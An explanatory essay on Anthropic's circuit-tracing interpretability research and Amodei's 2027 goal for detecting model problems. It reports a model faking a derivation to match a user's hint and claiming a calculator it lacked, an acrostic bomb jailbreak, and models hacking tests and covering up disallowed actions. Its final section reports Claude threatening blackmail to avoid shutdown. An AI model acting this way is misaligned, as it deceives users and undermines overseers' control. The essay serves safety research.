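# Joshua Batson's interpretability work and Dario Amodei's "The Urgency of Interpretability"

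## What Amodei's essay promised and which results it relied on

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model works on the inside. On 27 March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published two interpretability papers. For a small set of prompts, they could show some of the steps that led from the question to Claude's answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew on those results in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published on 24 April about where the field should go. He argued that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, and set a goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

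Joshua Batson was the corresponding author of one of the March papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and the last of its 27 authors. He is a mathematician by training. The programme of Stanford's *CS25* seminar series, where he spoke that May, lists him as leader of the "circuits effort" in Anthropic's interpretability team and, before that, as a researcher in viral genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. In *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, he said he had spent seven years in biology, working at a computer. He explained that the paper has "biology" in its title because the work feels like running experiment after experiment on a messy organism that nobody designed. He still writes of "our team at Anthropic" in *Interpretability*, the abstract of an August 2026 talk (Batson, 2026).

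### Why a model's makers cannot read it

A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping. A language model has no such code for summarising a document. Its developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training algorithm, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says that these systems are "grown more than they are built". They are usually called black boxes, which is slightly misleading, because Anthropic can look at every number in Claude, though doing so explains almost nothing.

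An artificial neuron is a small unit that takes in numbers from other units and passes one on. Between 2014 and 2020, Olah and others were able to interpret some neurons in image models. For instance, they found one that responded to cars and drew on neurons that detected wheels lower in the picture. When the founders of Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, they found that a few neurons again had a clear meaning, but most responded to unrelated words and ideas.

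They attributed the jumble to superposition, which means a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A thousand neurons can hold only a thousand fully independent patterns of activity, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly. The overlapping patterns interfere little with one another as long as only a few are active at a time.

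The tool that got researchers past this was the sparse autoencoder, which came from signal processing. It is a second, simpler network, trained on recordings of the first one's activity. Its task is to rewrite each recording as a sum of patterns from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Here $x$ is the list of neuron activities at one point in the model, each $d$ is a fixed pattern across those neurons, and each $f$ is the strength of that pattern at that moment. Training pushes the sum towards $x$ while keeping nearly all the $f$s at zero. Keeping them at zero is the "sparse" part, and it tends to make the patterns readable.

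A feature is a pattern that corresponds to something a person can recognise. Some features are specific, such as Batson's example of podcast hosts, and others are abstract, such as Amodei's example of "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to label them. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. In 2024 they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

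A list of features doesn't show how they interact. A circuit is a group of features that act on one another to carry out a step of the computation. The March 2025 papers looked for circuits using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, published the same day as the papers, Kahn (2025) quoted Batson as saying that the method divides the model into pieces that are unlike the original neurons but let researchers see which part does what.

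### The case for hurrying

Amodei starts from the claim that many of the risks of AI result from its opacity. Developers can question a model and watch what it does, but if they worry that it deceives people, its behaviour is poor evidence. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Opacity also keeps the dispute about deception unsettled. In April 2025, he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" having such thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both camps.

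More recently, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators of such cases often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to the use Amodei had in mind for interpretability.

Amodei makes a similar case about misuse. Filters can stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, but there are a huge number of ways to get past them ("jailbreaks"), and developers discover each one only when somebody tries it. Amodei suggests that if developers could see inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically, but he does not describe how this would work. He also mentions some smaller problems caused by opacity. For example, lenders cannot use these models for mortgage decisions where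 the law requires an explanation.

Amodei next argued that interpretability, long thought hopeless, had begun to work. Finally, he argued that interpretability was in a race with the intelligence of the models. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing of how such systems work. Partial progress counts in this race because each advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more problems.

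### Two promises with different dates

The essay's 2027 goal is a company goal for Anthropic. Amodei also makes a longer-term personal forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will have become a reliable way to check even very advanced models for faults, which he calls an "MRI for AI". Counting from the essay's publication, that would be between April 2030 and April 2035.

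News reports conflated detecting a model's problems with understanding the model, which is a much larger goal. Gülen (2025), published the day after the essay, gives both dates correctly in the article, but its headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, replaces detecting problems with decoding the whole model. The full headline of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* describes Amodei as aiming "to understand AI models by 2027".

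The 2027 goal requires methods that reliably detect more than half of a model's problems, but it does not require anyone to explain or fix them. Amodei asks more of the MRI. It should have a high probability of catching a wide range of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks, and it should map the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. It also has to work on the most advanced systems. Developers would scan a model, train it further to address what they found, and scan it again. Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic clears its most capable models for release.

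In fairness to the headline writers, the two descriptions overlap. Finding "a wide range of issues" with "high probability" is close to "reliably" detecting "most" problems, and Amodei never says how the two differ.

Amodei also doesn't define "reliably" or "most". To judge whether tools find most of a model's problems, we would need to know the total, including the problems nobody has found. Researchers can confidently count only the faults they planted themselves. "Reliably" might mean that the tools seldom miss a fault, that they seldom raise a false alarm, or that a second team would get the same answer. The verdict also depends on which models count, since tools might find most faults in last year's models but few in this year's. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Anthropic and a critic could therefore honestly disagree about whether the goal had been met.

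If the geniuses arrive in 2027 and the MRI in 2030 at the earliest, they will exist for years before the MRI can examine them. Amodei saw this gap and made three recommendations to narrow it. He wanted companies, universities and independent researchers to put more work into interpretability. He wanted governments to require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also wanted export controls on chips to China to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on getting interpretability right. On the fast forecast, even a full two-year lead would run out at the end of 2029, a few months before the earliest date in his bet.

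The other way to buy time is to slow down, which Amodei thought in 2025 was unlikely to work. In a footnote, he compared fighting the market head-on to trying to stop a freight train with your toe. He has since changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Interpretability is still part of his argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

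### Where the circuit results come in

The March 2025 results first appear at the end of the essay's short history of the field. Amodei explains that when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Texas" feature as an intermediate step to "Austin". He then mentions that researchers can see how a model plans rhymes ahead when writing poetry and how it shares concepts across languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), for which Batson was the contact, includes all three as case studies.

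Amodei returns to the circuits results when he explains his optimism. He felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" because of recent progress, "especially the results on circuits and on interpretability-based testing of models". In the testing, one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams, some of them using interpretability tools, tried to find it. Batson helped to lead the circuits work, which is one of the two reasons Amodei singles out, a few lines before his bet on an "MRI for AI".

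This is the only documented connection between the two men's work. Amodei does not name Batson in the essay. He thanks Tom McGrath, Martin Wattenberg, Chris Olah, Ben Buchanan and "many people within Anthropic" for comments on drafts. Olah is a co-author of the paper, but any claim that Batson contributed to the essay or its dates would be a guess.

Lindsey and colleagues present their circuit results as "existence proofs", evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain case. They warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits, and say there is a "very significant" likelihood that it would miss the computation that mattered. Hand-picked successes, however many there are, can't show that interpretability will "reliably detect most" model problems, because that is a claim about a rate. Amodei bases his optimism on the speed of improvement. He points out that a year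 earlier nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. That is a reasonable basis for a bet on 2030 or 2035, but a weaker one for a goal less than three years away.

### What Amodei conceded

Amodei was open about how much work remained. Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he wrote that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most 3% of them. Whether the rest matter depends on whether they include the model's faults, which can't be determined from the 3%. The team had also found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

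He also conceded a gap between theory and use. He imagines researchers knowing every feature and every circuit, and asks, "So what?" That is a fair question for the field, whose aim, according to Sharkey, Chughtai and a large group of colleagues including Batson, is to understand the mechanisms of neural networks in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. In April 2025 Amodei's main example of such a use was the planted-flaw exercise, and he thought model scanning was so undeveloped that lawmakers would not know what to require. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities substantially over the year to December 2026, away from the long-term project of fully understanding models and towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

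In a footnote, Amodei also limits how the MRI should be used, even if it works. Machine-learning developers train a model on one set of data, the training set, and then measure it on a test set it has never seen. Amodei proposes the same division for alignment, the work of making a model's aims and conduct what its developers intend. The usual methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are the training set. Interpretability should be the test set, an independent check on whether the model is aligned or has only learned to look aligned.

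Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a production model on what interpretability tools show. Suppose a feature is active when a model deceives, and training penalises that feature. The model might stop deceiving, or it might learn to deceive through another pattern that the tools do not detect. Either change would reduce the penalty equally, so developers could no longer treat the feature's inactivity as evidence that the model is not deceiving.

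Amodei adds that the same problem can arise more slowly, even if nobody trains on the readings directly. Developers who scan a model, adjust the training and scan again are gradually selecting for models that pass the scan. He advises against doing this too many times in one production run, but gives no figure for how many is too many. The footnote is attached to the sentence in which a doctor scans, treats and scans again. That comparison fits badly, because a hospital scanner does not get worse at finding tumours when doctors act on its pictures.

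## What the circuit-tracing experiments showed

Circuit tracing is the procedure behind the results that Amodei cited. Researchers build a readable substitute for part of a model, trace one answer through it, and then check the trace with experiments on the real model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Batson was the corresponding author of *Circuit Tracing* too.

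### How the method works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its neuron layers transform the information at each position. Superposition makes the neurons hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced the neuron layers and kept the attention layers.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a snapshot of a model's activity, whereas a transcoder learns to do a neuron layer's job: it takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It does this through features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

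$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the information arriving at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ lists how strongly each of that layer's features responds. JumpReLU sets any response below a threshold to zero. The second equation adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to layer $\ell$. The total, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, is the transcoder's guess at $y^{\ell}$, the output of the real neurons. Training minimises

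$$\sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left( c\, \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell} \right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the guess. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty rises with a feature's activity and the size of what the feature writes. The tanh function makes the penalty level off, and the constant $c$ sets how soon, so training mostly reduces the number of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and on average 235 of them were active on a given token.

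Letting features write to many layers keeps the traces short. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that worked one layer at a time produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in the first layer. The shorter trace is much easier to read, but if the real model passes the concept along step by step, the cross-layer version gets the same result through different steps.

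For each prompt, the researchers then correct the substitute so that it matches the real model exactly. They copy the attention patterns from the real model's run, hold them fixed, and add error terms that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives Haiku's output, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way inside.

Fixing the attention patterns, along with some scaling factors, makes the arithmetic simple. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

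$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

or the source's activity times the strength of the connection. Starting from the output, the researchers compute these contributions back to the words of the prompt. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then look at examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the feature, and group it by hand with others that play a similar role.

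The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress one group of features in Haiku itself, or switch on another, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which left less room to adjust them to fit the results. The tests are still coarse. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they kept attention fixed during the tests too.

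### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both lead to "say Austin".

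Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which California features were active. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

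However, the memorised link seems to exist as well. The graph has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so reasoning and association work in parallel to favour the same word. A model could reach the same answer through both a sound mechanism and a faulty one, so a researcher looking for faults who stopped after finding the sound mechanism would miss the faulty one.

### A rhyme, a sum and a false derivation

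Three other experiments are relevant to whether researchers could catch a model misreporting its own reasoning. In one, Haiku had to finish a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

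When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". Steering the planned words had no effect at any other token. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme, promoting the "like" that introduces the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

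The experiment shows that researchers can sometimes read a model's plan before any sign of it appears in the text. In principle, they could compare that plan with what the model says it intends, though nobody asked Haiku what it was planning in this experiment. Failing to find a plan would not show that the model had none. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. In the rest, either Haiku did not plan or the transcoder had no features for the words it planned.

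Haiku gave a false account of its reasoning when it added 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping its rough estimate. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

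When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the one, add the tens. The graph showed that it had used the parallel paths instead. The explanation was wrong but not a lie, because Haiku had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learning to add had not given it the ability to report how it does so. A tool that treated every mismatch between a model's explanation and its mechanism as deception would therefore flag ordinary sums. To show deception, researchers would need further evidence, such as signs that the model represented the true account and withheld it.

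The graph may also misrepresent how the model adds. In an August 2025 report from Anthropic and four other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to separate evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Transcoders can "shatter" this helix into many separate features, which then look like entries in a memorised addition table. If that happened here, the graph correctly shows which inputs lead to which outputs but shows the wrong method of calculation.

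The last experiment is the most relevant to safety auditing. Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out a derivation that gave the cosine as 0.8 and the answer as 4. According to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

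Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku changed its derivation to reach the new one. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

The method can therefore detect when a model works backwards but presents its steps as a forward derivation. Some of this evidence does not require interpretability, since anyone can change the hint and see the answer change to match. The graph adds an account of how the false step arose within a single response. Lindsey and colleagues knew roughly what to look for, and they acknowledge that an audit with no prior suspicion would be harder. In another version of the problem, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph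 showed no sign of a calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that it had missed one.

### How much the graphs leave out

These examples are all successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The estimate is a rough judgement about prompts the researchers chose, so we can't infer from it what share of Claude's everyday work the method could explain.

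The substitute is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested it without the error terms on a small 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded the easiest tokens. That figure does not cover Haiku. The match may well be worse there, because the transcoder left 21.7% of the neuron layers' output unexplained in Haiku, compared with about 11.5% in the research model. The researchers also compared how the corrected substitute and the real model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, both had changed in similar directions, but the discrepancies compounded over the following layers.

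Better training has helped a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) describes a transcoder that shares a fixed number of active features across all layers instead of setting a separate limit for each layer. The main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to answer that avoids the error terms. Across 100 prompts, the new design raised this score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

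Other researchers doubt that the trained substitute is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons. On the city-to-capital task, they found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". In its tests, neurons with small learned corrections reproduced the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did.

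These findings conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoders substantially outperformed neurons. But they support the Dallas result, because a two-step circuit that researchers can find without a transcoder is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues had called their method a stepping stone and did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best tool in the long run.

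#### Attention

The method's most serious gap in March 2025 was that its graphs could not explain why the real model attended to one token and not another, because the researchers copied the attention patterns from that model. For example, they asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, offering 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", back to the "B" in the list of options, but it did not show how Haiku selected the correct option.

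Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), again co-authored by Batson, filled part of this gap. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the features at both positions, so the researchers split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In the wartime question, they found that certain parts of the attention layers favour tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. They could shift Haiku's answer by suppressing that feature on 1945 and adding it to a wrong option.

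The researchers still could not fully trace how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid some of the inputs. Their method also used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influence through the neuron layers was no longer a plain sum.

Others have since worked on the same problem. The research group OpenMOSS built graphs with readable parts for attention as well as for neurons, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Yet *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 paper that proposes another approach, still starts from the premise that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token".

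#### Time and length

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that a trained researcher needed one to two hours to read a graph, and testing it could take longer. In a blog post about the work, Anthropic said the analysis took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

Several groups have tried to automate the reading of attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automatically groups related features, and *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions of the parts of a graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label graphs for 100 prompts like the Dallas one. Those prompts suit automation because they are short and the middle step is known in advance. When *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method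 to models that also process images, human experts still had to work out the final circuit. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues lists graphs for thousands of tokens among its open questions.

### Whether other models work the same way

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools for use on open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). By the time of the joint report, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The Dallas result also held up in Google's Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. Gemma activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, and it has the same kind of shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. Anthropic researchers, including Batson, helped write the joint report, so the neuron-based result from Arora and colleagues is the more independent confirmation.

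The rhyming result is more mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It tends to be active on the line break after a couplet's first line, where Haiku's planned words also appeared. The researchers could use the feature to steer the rhyme. A similar feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was not active on the line break.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found another pattern in larger open models such as Qwen-3 14B. These models did little planning at the start of the second line and only detected near its end that a rhyme was due.

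*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to look for the coming rhyme. The probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the new line, and in the Gemma-3 family this gap grew with model size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The evidence that Haiku plans is stronger because the interventions changed what it wrote, but it doesn't show that language models in general plan their rhymes before starting the line.

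The joint report compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", records of a single run of a program. A graph can help show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. A successful intervention confirms a mechanism only in the case tested. Every graph has error terms and many have parallel paths, so a researcher who finds one mechanism can't conclude that nothing else contributed. An auditor could therefore use a graph to support a suspicion about a particular answer, but not to rule out problems with the model.

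## What Batson has said about the method's reach and pace

Batson has discussed these limits publicly several times and made a few rough forecasts. We have found no public comment by him on the 2027 goal, so we don't know whether he expects Anthropic to meet it. He came closest in June 2025, when a podcast host asked him about the longer forecast in Amodei's essay.

His first forecast appeared on 27 March 2025, four weeks before the essay, so it can't be a response to it. He told Kahn that "in another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people think, because they "can just do all the experiments" they want. In his Stanford lecture that May, he added that Anthropic can study one "brain" a billion times, measuring and changing anything inside it, while neuroscientists struggle to record something like 0.1% of the neurons in the brains they study.

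The forecast runs until March 2027, but it will be hard to score because there is no common scale for knowledge about models and knowledge about people. It also sets a low bar for safety. Nobody can find most of a person's faults by examining their brain, so researchers could know more about models than about people and still miss most of a model's problems.

### How much the graphs reveal

During the Stanford lecture, someone on Zoom asked whether Batson had carefully selected his examples and whether the method worked for most sentences. He replied that researchers learn something about most of the prompts they try. For about 40% of prompts, he said, they can see "some non-trivial part of what's going on", though not all of it.

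The *Biology* paper reports a lower figure, with satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since a researcher can see a non-trivial part of a mechanism and still find the result unsatisfying. Batson also gave his figure off the cuff, and it comes from a machine transcript. Neither figure measures how often the method would find a fault, because the prompts on which a model misbehaves could be among those the graphs fail to explain.

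Batson added that starting a graph takes only 60 seconds of a person's time, and that researchers don't need to form hypotheses first. That makes the method easy to try on many prompts. Most of the effort goes into reading the graph afterwards.

Another listener asked what decides whether Haiku does a calculation properly or works backwards from the user's hint. Batson said the team could tell which strategy had produced an answer but did not know why Haiku had used it. He suspected that Haiku runs both at once and uses the more confident one. He also thought attention might largely determine which one it uses. The graphs did not explain attention, so if he was right, "we would be totally blind to what's going on here".

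The later paper on attention explained only part of this selection. The unexplained part matters for safety because a developer who knows that a model sometimes fakes a derivation will want to know when it will do so.

Batson was also modest about the features. One "Texas" feature in the Dallas graph responds to phrases such as "everything's bigger in Texas", and another responds to the state's politics and courts. He said such features were "a way to break apart the network" and that he was not claiming they were the right way. They were the team's best guess at which parts to study, and he accepted that dividing the network this way loses a lot. A second team might therefore divide the same computation differently. That would be tolerable for finding faults as long as both teams' tools flagged the same ones.

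When a listener asked about convincing graphs that failed under testing, Batson said the team had "maybe been lucky". The best hypotheses had held up, he said, with some small failures. He imagined a plot comparing how compelling each graph looked with how well the interventions worked. An auditor would need something like that plot to know how far to trust a graph that nobody had time to test.

### How soon researchers might answer harder questions

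Batson gave his fullest account of the field's pace in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a podcast episode that the legal publication Lawfare released on 30 May. The host, Kevin Frazier, asked whether the field's understanding of models was at a kindergarten or third-grade level. Batson said it was "still in elementary school" but that interpretability was advancing about as fast as AI, partly because researchers use the models to help.

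Batson said that two years earlier his team was studying a single-layer model, about the simplest that could produce a word. A year earlier, it had mapped the concepts in a frontier model but did not know how they fitted together. Now it could follow a small production model step by step on prompts of about 100 words. He thought every nine months to a year brought as much progress as ten years would in most fields.

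This is impressive, but the last step produced deeper explanations of a smaller model. The map of concepts covered Claude 3 Sonnet, while the step-by-step traces covered Haiku. If the team has to start again with each larger model, its rate of progress on small ones is a poor guide to when it will catch up.

Batson expected "much better accountings" of models in another year. He did not think it made sense to talk about "solving" interpretability, any more than solving biology or law, and preferred to name questions that people want answered. He and Frazier had been discussing panels of AI judges, so his examples were which parts of the input caused a decision, where in training the answer came from, and what values each judge was applying. He thought researchers would have "some traction" on such questions "in a year or two".

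That forecast runs to about the spring of 2027, so its timing overlaps with Anthropic's goal, but "some traction" is a much weaker prediction than reliable detection of most problems. Neither man mentioned the essay. Batson says the March papers came out "last month", so the two men probably recorded the conversation in April, perhaps before Amodei published the essay.

Batson also described ways to check an AI judge without interpretability. Researchers could rerun a case with one fact removed and see whether the verdict changed. They could also have one model write down the relevant facts and a second model decide from that text alone, so that people could read everything that passed between them. But he noted that if the first model were biased against Texans, it could slant its summary, and the second could pick up on the slant. He expected evidence from inside the models to supplement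 such methods.

### Whether interpretability will arrive too late

Jacob Goldstein, the host of *What's Your Problem?*, brought up Amodei's essay when he interviewed Batson in June 2025. In his summary, interpretability would probably arrive in five or ten years, which might be too late. That is a loose version of the essay's "MRI for AI" forecast, and it leaves out the 2027 goal.

The transcript attributes the words "be too late", followed by "Yes", to Batson. He may have finished Goldstein's sentence for him, or the transcript may mark the change of speaker in the wrong place. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that Batson agreed interpretability will be late, especially since he immediately gave two reasons for "real hope".

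The first was that researchers do not have to understand everything to make a difference. They could already tell from a model's internals whether it had solved a maths problem, made up an answer or worked backwards from a hint, even if the final number was the same. Batson thought they could answer other broad questions in the same way, such as what goal a model is pursuing or who it takes the user to be. His evidence covers only the maths, where the team knew which strategies to look for.

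His second reason was that the models will help. Anthropic was already having an advanced version of Claude examine features, suggest what they do and help check the answers. More capable models will be harder to explain, but they will also be better at this work. If Batson is right, the race Amodei described is closer than it looks, because more capable models also speed up interpretability. But the assisting model might share the faults researchers are looking for, so they would need a way to check its work.

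Neither reason comes with a date. Both support the view that partial progress is useful, which Amodei holds as well.

#### The backstop

Goldstein also asked whether developers could simply train a model to explain how it reached an answer. Batson asked how anyone would know that the explanation was true. If they asked the model a further question, they would have to check that answer too. Looking inside the model is the "backstop". Researchers can switch a feature off, see what changes, and use the result to judge whether the model's explanation is honest. They can also check whether training meant to make the model more honest is working.

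This is close to Amodei's proposal that interpretability should serve as a test set. However, Batson also suggested that developers might train a model to describe its reasoning as researchers had found it by looking inside the model. That would make interpretability a less independent test, unless developers checked the model on kinds of reasoning left out of the training. Batson was thinking aloud and did not discuss this problem.

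The backstop works only as well as researchers can see inside the model. At this point in the interview, Batson said they could see "exactly what's happening", which is more than the papers support. Elsewhere he was more careful, saying that thirty million features had been enough to see a lot, "though far from everything", and that extracting more takes more resources. He expected explanations of models to be complicated even with a sharper view, as any good account of the immune system is, because that system involves some 2,000 genes and 150 types of cell.

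#### A jailbreak that changed the training

Batson gave one example of a circuit finding that affected how Anthropic trains its models. It involved a jailbreak in which the user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and tells the model to explain how to make one. The graphs showed that the model assembled the word letter by letter, without activating any features for the concept of a bomb. It then began to answer. Features for harmful requests started at about 7% of their usual strength and grew as the answer went on, until they overrode the model's tendency to continue and it stopped.

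Anthropic was already training its models on examples of stopping mid-sentence, and the finding convinced the team that it needed many more. Goldstein asked whether this had worked, but Batson did not report a result. The example shows that interpretability can help developers decide how to fix a fault, though it did not help them detect this one, which was already visible in the model's output.

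Batson said his work had made him less worried about AI, because things seem less mysterious once people begin to understand them. He was "not yet worried about today's models", but he described the "wildness" of the development process, in which one version might hack its tests and the next might seem to have a split personality. He was talking about the models of June 2025, so his reassurance does not extend to the far more capable ones that followed.

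### Later statements

The CBS programme *60 Minutes* featured Batson's team in a November 2025 broadcast, which Fortune (2025) also covered. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes the stress test that Batson discussed. In the test, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. When it learned that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair, it threatened to expose him.

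When Claude recognised that it was about to be shut down, Batson's team saw patterns of activity they identified as panic. Batson said that when Claude read about the affair, it saw an opportunity for blackmail. Anthropic later made changes, and Claude stopped attempting blackmail in the test, but CBS News does not report whether the team's findings guided those changes. As with the jailbreak, researchers looked inside the model to explain behaviour they had already seen. The article contains nothing from Batson about timing.

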